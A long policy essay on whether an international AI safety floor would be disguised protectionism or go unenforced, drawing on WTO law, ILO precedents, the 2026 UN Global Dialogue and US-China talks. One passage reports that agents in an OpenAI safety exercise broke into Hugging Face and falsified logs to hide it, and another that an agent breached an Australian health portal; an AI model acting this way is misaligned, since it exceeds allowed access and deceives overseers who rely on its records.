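Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, described how few countries have notable AI models and large amounts of computing power at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software, American institutions released 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent.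 Together, the two countries accounted for 88 per cent of the models and 90 per cent of that computing power.

A duty on frontier developers would therefore cost Bangladesh or Ethiopia almost nothing as producers, whereas a social clause could have put Bangladesh's main export industry at risk.

Poor countries have more at stake as users of AI than as developers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes governments that depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and that must choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. An open-weight model's parameters are published, so anyone can download it and run it without paying per use or sending data abroad. For a hospital in Lagos, cheap access to a good model is the equivalent of the low-wage advantage in the labour debate. A floor would threaten that access if it raised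 prices, delayed releases or removed the open models.

### What developing countries said in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the session on safety, Pakistan's delegate made the complaint closest to those of the 1990s. The delegate said that a few states and firms were setting the standards through national safety institutes in which most of the world had no voice, so developing countries would get standards that were "exported rather than shared". The delegate also said that making national rules compatible must not become "a mechanism through which the rules of a few become binding on the many".

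Bangladesh made nearly the same point. Brazil defended each state's right to its own regulation and wanted developing countries to be more than "rule takers". South Africa was more worried about fragmentation and warned that pursuing digital sovereignty could produce silos and uneven standards. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. That demand is not in the transcript, though a sentence may be missing near the end of the speech.

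Nobody in the session called safety standards protectionist, and several speakers wanted more of them. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards, and Brazil supported independent audits. In September, Bogantes Zamora and her co-chair Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, went further in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), proposing that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

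This is very different from the WTO's 1996 meeting in Singapore, where most developing countries wanted the organisation to do no work on labour. But the governments in Geneva had less to fear, because the session was about making national rules compatible, nobody proposed closing a market, and neither the American nor the Chinese government spoke.

One premise of the 1990s charge does apply to AI. Panagariya complained that rich countries had put only the issues that suited them on the agenda. Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, makes a similar complaint about AI safety. Most international safety work is about what a powerful model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or deceive its testers. Many of the harms in Africa arise when an institution uses an ordinary system badly. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and a welfare system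 that allows no appeal. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported that translation software had rendered antibiotics as insecticides, a mistake a model could make even if it had passed every frontier test.

Orembo calls the frontier risks legitimate, so this is an argument for a wider floor rather than for rejecting one. But a wider floor would bring its own difficulty, because it would cover many more companies, including small local ones that a frontier floor would not.

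Developing countries also complain that they cannot check whether a model is safe. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," Pakistan's delegate said. Bąk, Sarin and Mak write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026) that AI systems are reaching many countries in Asia and the Pacific before regulators there can evaluate or challenge them.

The same concern appears in the written submissions that the UN collected before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) calls for financing and measurable progress. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers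 and civil society take part.

India's government did not speak in the safety session, so the main evidence of its position is its domestic policy. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, India's 2025 AI guidelines are non-binding and build on existing laws, though they also envisage an AI safety institute. A binding floor would require India to accept internationally what it has declined to enact at home. If India joined LaForge and Orr's middle-power plan, it would itself face the charge of protectionism, because it would be one of the importers closing their markets to American companies.

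At the meeting, a speaker from an Indian research centre asked for a common system for reporting AI incidents. He was standing in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time, which he gave as an example of why people from poor countries are missing from such meetings.

### The American and Chinese complaints

American critics already call European technology rules trade barriers. USTR (2026) sent Congress its annual report on foreign barriers to American exports on 31 March 2026. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, the report lists the EU AI Act, as the 2025 report did, and adds the AI rules of five more jurisdictions. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, told USTR that the Act is one of several EU laws that each cost, or will probably cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. ICLE expects the indirect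 costs, such as delayed products, to be much larger.

For a company with revenue of $100 billion, $100 million is a tenth of one per cent. The indirect costs could matter more, but they are much harder to measure, and ICLE was making its case to a trade office that was collecting complaints.

The dispute extends to rules unrelated to safety. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) sets out how Washington could start a Section 301 investigation into the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large online platforms, if talks with Brussels fail. Most of the companies the Act covers are American. A floor that applied only to the largest AI models would cover a similar set of companies and would probably meet the same response.

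Public Citizen replies that USTR should not treat public-interest laws, such as those on privacy, as trade barriers, and that threats against such laws may push countries towards suppliers outside the United States. But the American complaint has more force than the poor countries' charge did, because India and Malaysia could only block a new WTO rule, while the United States can put tariffs on the exports of any government whose rule it dislikes. The forced-labour tariffs of 2026 would also make other governments slow to trust an AI floor sponsored by Washington.

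The American charge would be strongest if the floor came from industries that compete with imports. Some European developers, notably France's Mistral, would gain if American rivals left, but the AI Act binds them too. Most of the detailed proposals for a floor come from researchers. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora note that several heads of leading AI companies are calling for slower development, and industries undercut by foreign goods rarely do that. However, American companies face cheap Chinese competition in open-weight models, so a rule against those models would deserve more suspicion.

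China's documented complaints at the WTO about EU digital rules concern cybersecurity more than AI safety. In June 2023 China questioned the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, according to the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023). *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that in May 2026 China objected to a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate certain countries as security risks. The WTO's services council has also discussed complaints about cybersecurity rules in China and Viet Nam and about India's measures on mobile apps, according to Third World Network. Since governments already challenge each other's security rules as trade barriers, they would probably challenge an AI safety floor too.

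China's government promoted open-source AI and help for developing countries in the global action plan on AI it published in July 2025. It has a commercial reason to support open-source AI, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Developing countries that rely on those models would share China's interest in keeping them available. A floor that restricted open-weight models could therefore unite China and much of the developing world in opposition, as the social clause united India, Malaysia and Brazil.

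### Who would suffer, and who would be in charge

The 1990s critics also argued that trade sanctions hurt the workers they were meant to help. For AI, the harm would depend largely on whether the floor binds companies or countries. If participating states blocked one American company's untested model, the loss would fall on that company and on customers in the states that chose the rule. If they blocked every product from an uncertified country, or stopped selling it chips and models, as Trager and colleagues would allow, a Kenyan clinic could suffer because Kenya had not set up a regulator.

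Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, gave a similar warning at the Geneva session. He said states with little capacity may have to adopt dominant frameworks that do not fit their circumstances, or risk exclusion from data flows, trade and investment.

The opponents of the social clause could also argue that labour standards belonged to the ILO. No organisation has the same standing on AI. Pakistan wants the UN to develop safety norms, with all countries taking part as equals. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that advanced economies moved towards a harmonised child safety framework of their own at the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, with India, Kenya and Brazil among the invited partners. The American government told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.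 Opponents of an AI safety floor therefore cannot point to a single competent body, as ministers in Singapore pointed to the ILO. But the floor's sponsors have no such body either, and any forum they choose will look partial to somebody.

### Which WTO rules would apply

Companies mostly sell AI as an online service, so the main WTO agreement that applies is the GATS. Its most-favoured-nation rule covers nearly all services. Its rules on national treatment and market access bind a government only in the sectors it has agreed to open, and most governments drew up their lists in the 1990s. No WTO panel has decided which sector a chatbot belongs to. A company selling one would argue that it supplies computer services, which many governments opened. A government keeping it out could answer that a chatbot that diagnoses illness supplies medical services, which fewer governments opened.

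The closest precedent is a dispute over online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law kept its betting websites out of the United States, which had promised to open its market in recreational services. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated the ban on online supply as a quota of zero, which broke that promise. It accepted that the United States needed the ban to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that it also stopped American companies from taking online bets on horse races. A government that banned an AI model would likewise have to show that it applied the rule to its own developers.

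The GATS allows exceptions to protect public order and human life and health, and to enforce safety laws. It has a separate clause for essential security interests. A government may cite public order only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would probably qualify, but one that gives poor legal advice probably would not. As in the GATT, the general exceptions do not protect arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

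These rules pose a problem for the plan to certify countries. If Japan refused a thoroughly tested model because the developer's home country had no certificate, it would be doing much the same thing that the Appellate Body condemned in the shrimp case. The GATS lets governments recognise foreign certificates, but not in a way that discriminates between countries. Conditions on companies, such as those of LaForge and Orr, would be easier to defend.

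When AI is built into a product such as a car, a toy or a medical scanner, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies. It covers mandatory product requirements and the related testing and certification. A government must treat imports no worse than domestic products, and its requirements must not restrict trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The government must normally base its requirements on the relevant international standard, if one exists. If it does so for an aim such as safety, WTO panels presume that the requirements are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

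Azevedo (2024) reports in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that governments have already notified AI rules to the TBT Committee, where other members can comment on them. She leaves open whether the TBT Agreement applies to AI. Software that keeps changing after sale is hard to describe by fixed characteristics, and the agreement does not cover services.

The preference for international standards gives Pakistan's complaint some legal weight. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-safe tuna standard as an international standard because new countries could join the group of states that adopted it only by invitation. A safety test written by a closed group of rich countries' AI institutes could fail to qualify for the same reason.

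The ISO and the IEC, the two main bodies for industrial and electrical standards, are much more open. An IEC representative told the Geneva session that the IEC has one member per country and decides by consensus. By Azevedo's count, the two bodies had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and were working on 36 more. But formal openness does not guarantee that a Bangladeshi engineer will attend the meetings, and consensus takes time. A government in a hurry may prefer to write its own test and defend it under the exceptions.

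### Three possible floors

Suppose a group of states, mostly rich, closes its markets to AI that fails to meet a floor. The floor could take one of three forms:

- **Largest models only.** Developers must have a model tested and audited if they trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- **Audits for everyone.** Every AI provider, of any size, must pass an audit by a firm accredited in one of a few rich states.
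- **No uncertified open models.** Nobody may offer an open-weight model without a safety certificate.

The table applies the four tests of disguised protectionism.

| Floor | Who pays for compliance? | Who gains from refusal? | Does it treat like cases alike? | Does compliance bring relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models only | A few very rich companies | Rival developers | Mostly | Yes |
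| Audits for everyone | All providers, with small ones paying the largest share of their income | Large providers | On paper | Yes, for those who can afford the audit |
| No uncertified open models | Open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, and their users | Sellers of closed models, many of them American | Only if closed models face equivalent tests | Only if an open model can pass |

A floor for the largest models gives poor countries little to complain about. The United States would complain, because American companies would pay most of the bills. But those companies could regain access by passing the test, and the same duties would apply to a European or Japanese company that trained a model as large. The sponsors would lose that defence if they set the threshold just above the size of their own national champion's largest model.

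This floor's advantage for poor countries may not last. If computing needs keep falling at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations within six years to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities. Start-ups in many countries could train a model of that size, and those that did would have to pay for tests that only giant companies need today.

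Requiring every provider to be audited would hurt small providers much sooner. If an audit cost $500,000, a company that spent $1 billion training its model would add 0.05 per cent to its costs. A company in Nairobi that spent $250,000 adapting an open model to answer patients' questions in Swahili would triple its costs. The Nairobi company would pay the fee to a firm in London or New York, whose auditors may not speak Swahili. The rule would be the same for both companies, but ignoring local conditions could count as discrimination, as in the shrimp case. An Indian audit firm that could do the work for less would also have a complaint.

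Most of this is avoidable. The floor could exempt small, low-risk providers and accept audits by competent firms in any country. Costa Rica proposed working towards mutual recognition of tests and certificates. Orembo suggests a safety institute under the African Union, since most of Africa's 54 countries could not afford their own. Some governments already cooperate on testing. A researcher from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told the Geneva session that members of the international network of safety institutes had tested language models with a common method, each in different languages, and compared results.

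The ban on uncertified open models is the measure most likely to be called protectionist, because three groups could object to it together. Chinese developers would lose customers, users in poor countries would lose cheap models, and publishers of open models in the United States would lose the right to release uncertified ones. If the United States sponsored the ban, American sellers of closed models would gain each time an open model was refused certification.

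There is a safety reason to treat open models differently. A company can withdraw a closed model, watch for misuse and block a customer. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of this, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. So equal treatment need not mean identical tests. But the sponsors would have to show that the difference in danger justifies the difference in rules, and they would have to test closed models for the same dangerous abilities.

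The ban's worst feature could be requiring a certificate that no open model can get. If developers had to be able to recall a model, or prove that nobody could ever misuse it, open models could never comply and the ban on them would be permanent. A narrower rule, certifying any model that tests show does not give real help with a few named dangers, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, would be easier to defend. Public funds could pay for the tests so that developers could still offer models for free.

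### Whether any floor protects the incumbents

Some critics would reject all three floors, including the one for the largest models. They argue that a safety floor protects the companies that already lead, whatever their nationality, and that focusing on which countries pay overlooks this.

Their argument starts with fixed costs. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it on complying, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million spends 20 per cent. The leading companies also know most about frontier models, so regulators will depend on them to design the tests. According to Orembo, the safety institutes can examine proprietary models only under voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them. Bilge Demirköz, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the Geneva session that governance frameworks are rarely tested,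 and that when they are, the companies that develop the AI do the testing.

The charge of protectionism is stronger because today's leaders grew without a floor, while a future competitor from India or Brazil would have to meet one from the start. The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar accusation about trade policy, that rich countries industrialised behind tariffs and then "kicked away the ladder". On this view, the leading companies' calls for slower development are unsurprising, because slowing down benefits whoever is ahead.

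The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that a rule written to restrain large companies can strengthen them, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU, and dropped small suppliers more often than large ones. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

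The objection is very strong against requiring audits for everyone, and weaker against a floor for only the largest models. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations already costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so an audit is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford the training. Safety rules for aircraft and medicines also favour large firms, and few people would abolish them for that reason. Whether some entrenchment is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the models are, which cannot be judged from trade law or the labour precedents.

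The critics have a stronger case about who designs the tests. Publicly employed testers, legal powers to examine models, and seats for smaller developers would reduce the incumbents' influence. All of these cost money, and the governments that most want a say in the tests are often the least able to pay for them.

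## Would an AI safety floor go unenforced?

Even if an AI safety floor avoided accusations of protectionism, it could fail as many ILO Conventions have, because nobody could make an unwilling government or company comply. Of the six causes of the ILO's weakness, optional membership and disputed interpretation would probably do more damage to an AI floor than they have done to labour standards. Reliance on self-reporting would be about as serious a problem for AI as for labour standards. Weak sanctions, indifference to breaches abroad and the limited reach of inspectors could be milder problems for AI, at least in some places.

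### States that stay outside

When a state declines to ratify an ILO Convention, the ILO still has other states to supervise. An AI treaty without the United States and China would give its members little to supervise, since only 13 of the notable AI models released in 2025 came from other countries. Eight of the 13 were South Korean, according to government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

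The American government shows little interest in joining a binding treaty. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told reporters that he and President Xi both favoured at least minimal safety measures. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

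China is more willing to promote international bodies. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, though its original proposal included no inspectors or penalties. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

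The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House expected the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

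On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release but did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The governments had set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). No public account of that round seems to have appeared by the start of December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

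Bessent also said that in Shenzhen the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. By contrast, even an unratified ILO Convention gives unions a written text to quote.

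Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If they are right, a floor will have to work without the United States and China, the two states that matter most. That would mean imposing conditions on companies instead of waiting for their governments to ratify.

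### Companies that report on themselves

AI regulators, like the ILO's Committee of Experts, start from reports by those they supervise. Under the EU AI Act, developers evaluate their own models. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

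Few governments could check the developers' accounts for themselves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to August 2026 to assess how well prepared 24 countries were. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker on technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information misses any testing that governments do in secret, so they may be somewhat better prepared than the assessment found.

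The gap also affects the US–China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Without that duty, a government may learn of an incident only from its victims.

In labour disputes, the people who contradict a false report are often union members. With AI, that role may fall to whoever suffers the damage. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, which was putting them through a safety exercise. According to the dates in OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

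The agents also tried to conceal their actions by falsifying logs. A factory owner may keep false wage records, but here the system under test altered the evidence, so an inspector reading the logs could have been misled even if OpenAI had handed over everything honestly. This is a new problem for self-reporting, and labour inspection offers no remedy for it.

### Penalties for a breach

The European Commission has been able to fine developers and take models off the market since 2 August 2026, powers that go well beyond the ILO's. Four months is too short for a fine to have survived a challenge in the EU's courts, so nobody yet knows how well these powers will stand up there. The EU has already given companies more time to meet other parts of the AI Act, postponing the duties on high-risk systems in July to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported.

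The power to order a model off the market probably matters more than the fines. A company with revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. That is far more than a safety test costs, but a company that expected to earn $2 billion by releasing a model several months early might prefer to pay it. Treating a withdrawal order as a business expense would be much harder.

Outside the EU, the international arrangements provide no stronger enforcement than Article 33. The White House accord has no legal force, and the US–China understandings include no penalties. Individual governments can still act at home, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did when they blocked Grok, but each must decide for itself, as each ILO member does over Myanmar.

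### What the rules mean

ILO members argued from 1989 to 2026 about whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The United States and China have only begun to write shared rules on AI, and they use different names for the subject. The White House statement on the September summit used "SI", for superintelligence, and said the leaders had agreed on that wording, but China's foreign ministry used "AI".

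The meaning of "incident" is a more serious difficulty. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. Triolo expects a report to be due when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources, while Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent copied files from a Chinese server and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

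Such disputes would do more harm in AI than they did at the ILO because AI changes faster. A strike in 2026 is much like a strike in 1948, so an old Convention can still govern it. The International Court of Justice took two and a half years to answer the question about strikes, and an AI developer that won the same delay would probably have replaced the disputed model before the judges ruled.

A fixed training-compute threshold like the EU's is easy to apply but goes out of date. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead define frontier AI by what it can do, which keeps up with the technology but would let a company dispute whether each of its models qualified. Under either definition, somebody would need authority to decide within weeks which models were covered. Employers at the ILO fought for decades to stop a committee of experts from acquiring much less authority than that.

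### Harm that crosses borders

AI gives other states a better reason to act than labour abuses usually do, because a company's failure to control its system can directly affect other countries. Australia, for example, said that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached one of its government's health data portals.

A cross-border failure could also set off a crisis between governments. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, worried that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Governments can want to prevent such accidents out of self-interest, even if they don't care about workers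 or other people abroad.

This advantage covers only part of the problem. A welfare system that wrongly refuses payments harms people in one country, as a local sweatshop does. A government worried about foreign agents can also spend on its own cyber defences instead of trying to enforce a treaty abroad.

The temptation to cheat would also be larger under an AI safety floor. Exporters seem to gain little from violating core labour standards, but a developer that skips several months of testing may gain several months on its rivals, and its government may want it to have that lead. McGuire observes that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both wary of limits. If cheating could bring a military advantage, the fines and tariffs in current law may be too small to outweigh it.

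### Where inspectors can go

A frontier training run would be much easier for inspectors to find than a hidden sewing workshop, because it needs a large data centre full of specialised chips. If the relevant governments cooperated, an inspectorate of a few hundred people could probably watch the main sites, whereas the ILO has to deal with workplaces of every kind in 187 countries.

But knowing where the chips are does not reveal who uses them, because a company can rent computing power in another country without buying any hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict such remote access, which Chinese organisations had been using. The rules require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on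 HeadTopics, a site that reposts news. An international inspectorate would therefore need customer records from cloud companies as well as a map of the data centres. The licences that Trager and colleagues propose for data-centre operators would provide some of this information.

The advantage disappears after training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on machines that no inspector knows about. A company can also keep a model for use inside its own laboratory, where the EU's rules do little. Only the two armed forces will know whether a human really took part in a military decision.

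### Whether middle powers have the leverage

Since the United States can stay outside a treaty, LaForge and Orr's plan relies on access to middle powers' markets. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers lack the leverage to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and should stop trying.

Leicht concedes that a rule about sales in Europe may change how a developer trains its models everywhere, because it can hardly build a wholly separate product for one market. He also thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is an effective way to apply the Act's most safety-related rules. But he expects that when a duty becomes burdensome, the developer will use its own economic weight and enlist the American government, and the EU will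 give way.

He also argues that regulating foreign companies worked best while few politicians were paying attention. The EU's GDPR became hard to reverse because companies had already built their systems around it. Now that governments treat AI as a strategic asset, opposition comes earlier. He thinks even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

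Whether a developer complies depends heavily on the cost of the duty, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a developer would lose $3 billion a year by leaving the coalition's market, and the coalition's tests cost $100 million. The developer should take the tests even if it thinks the chance of enforcement is only one in ten, because refusing would have an expected cost of $300 million. If the tests also delayed its releases everywhere by six months, at a cost of $2 billion, it would comply only if it thought the chance of enforcement was above two in three. If the market were half as large, it would leave even if enforcement were certain.

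On these figures, middle powers could enforce tests and incident reports but not a long pause in development. Leicht's argument is strong against treaties to stop superintelligence but weaker against a modest floor. Brookings, which also thinks Europe has relied too heavily on regulation, accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies.

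Advocates of the stricter middle-power agreement recognise that Washington could press members one at a time. They suggest very heavy penalties for any government that defects. They also think severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give members time to strengthen their military deterrence. But they concede that the coalition would hold only if its members' leaders were convinced that superintelligence threatened their own states, whether through catastrophe or domination by one superpower.

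Leicht discusses a plan of this kind from Conjecture and ControlAI. He calls it honest about what influencing the superpowers would take, but thinks governments would never accept a strategy with no way out and large rewards for defecting. Heavy exit penalties only partly solve this problem, because a government that expects to need a way out can refuse to join. In 1919, sceptics made the same objection to automatic sanctions in the ILO.

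### The risk of American retaliation

Brookings expects the United States to react even if middle powers merely build more of their own industrial AI. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms for foreign users of American cloud services, or use its security alliances to discourage governments from taking part. It could also impose tariffs under Section 232, which allows them on national-security grounds. A coalition that shut out American models would give Washington a much stronger reason to react.

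The United States can also cut off access to American AI. In June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A coalition can threaten to stop buying American AI, but its hospitals and banks may already depend on that AI, and Washington could cut off the supply first.

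A draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, suggests another kind of pressure. The letter concerns Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the draft warns governments that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target is China's new organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power floor. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

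Washington already sets its forced-labour tariffs separately for each economy, so it could offer a lower rate to the first government that left a coalition. The EU's members are harder to separate this way because they share one trade policy.

The United States also depends on its partners in Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply machines, materials and memory chips that American AI companies need. Brookings advises these partners not to threaten to withhold supplies, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht agrees that the leverage is real but says using it would be "economically suicidal". The leverage may still restrain Washington, which would have to consider its own shortages before starting a long dispute.

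### What the WTO can still do

The WTO has since lost much of the power to authorise sanctions that supporters of the social clause wanted to use. The Appellate Body should have seven members, and three of them hear each appeal. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their authority. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

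Panels still hear cases, but the WTO's members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Norway and Switzerland had won their cases but could not obtain permission to retaliate. If the United States responded to an AI floor with tariffs on Japanese cars, Japan could end up in the same position.

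In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, and Japan joined them later. The United States and India have stayed out. China could therefore take a complaint about a European or Japanese AI rule to a final decision, and the arbitrators would probably ask the questions the Appellate Body asked in the shrimp and seal cases. The United States, the government most likely to retaliate, could respond to the same rule with tariffs and block any final ruling against them, so the coalition would have to follow WTO law more closely than the United States would.

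The EU has passed laws to fill part of this gap. Since 2021 it has been able to retaliate when a government loses before a panel, appeals to the empty court and refuses arbitration. A 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, also lets it impose tariffs or limit trade in services in response to economic pressure on its policies, if enough member states agree that coercion has occurred. A smaller economy could pass a similar law but would have much less trade to withhold.

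### Rewards for compliance

Cambodia's factories accepted inspectors partly because good results could increase the country's export quota. An AI floor could similarly offer something scarce to companies or countries that let inspectors in. Computing time would suit this better than chips, which are hard to recall after delivery. A cloud provider can renew or withdraw computing time each year, as the United States did with the quota bonus.

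The leading American developers already have chips and customers, so this reward would mean little to them. They might value a single test that all the members accepted, since they would no longer have to take several. That could be worth millions of dollars to a developer, but it probably wouldn't justify a six-month delay.

For poorer countries, the reward would depend on the US government, which controls exports of the most advanced chips as part of its rivalry with China. The suspension of Anthropic's models also showed that foreign users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A government has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for access it may lose anyway.

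Publishing inspectors' findings, which seems to have raised compliance in Cambodia, would be cheaper. A bank might avoid a developer whose model had failed a security test. But a full description of how a model helps hackers would itself be useful to them, whereas an ILO inspector can report a blocked fire exit without making the factory more dangerous. AI inspectors would have to leave out some details, and buyers would have to trust the inspectors.

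### Action against one company

The USMCA's rapid-response mechanism settled most of its cases by acting against individual factories. An AI regulator could borrow its open complaint process and short deadlines. If an employee reported that a developer had skipped a required test on a model, the regulator could suspend only that model's sales during the review. Rivals and whole countries would keep their market access, so the suspension would be easier to defend against a charge of protectionism.

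Speed would be a problem, even with the USMCA's deadlines. Mexico has up to 55 days to agree to a review and complete it, while the attack on Hugging Face took three days. A union can win back a dismissed worker's job months later, but nobody can retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Complaints could therefore supplement pre-release tests but not replace them.

The bargaining positions are also reversed. Mexico accepted the mechanism to keep its access to a much larger market, and even then the United States limited its use against American factories. Middle powers would be asking the larger economy to accept the same intrusion. Without Washington's consent, they could stop sales in their own territory, but they could enter a laboratory in California only if the company let them.

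### Help for states without inspectors

Many countries lack AI testers, as Cambodia lacked factory inspectors. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies that more countries can use. A shared team in East Africa, for example, could test the medical chatbots that local clinics use, in their patients' languages. This would partly address Pakistan's complaint in Geneva.

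Such help would work best where the company that runs the system is local and has to answer to the regulator. It would help much less with frontier models. A trained tester in Dhaka could query a foreign model but would still need the developer's permission to examine how it works. The United States and China already have capable testers, and more training would not make either government bind itself to an international floor.

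The help would also have to be permanent, because tests go out of date as models improve. AI developers could pay part of the cost, as factories and buyers do in Cambodia, though governments would have to stop them from choosing their own examiners. Poorer governments may also have to choose between donors. China's new organisation and an American-led group could offer different tests, and if Washington sent the State Department's letter, a government that accepted help from one might lose it from the other.
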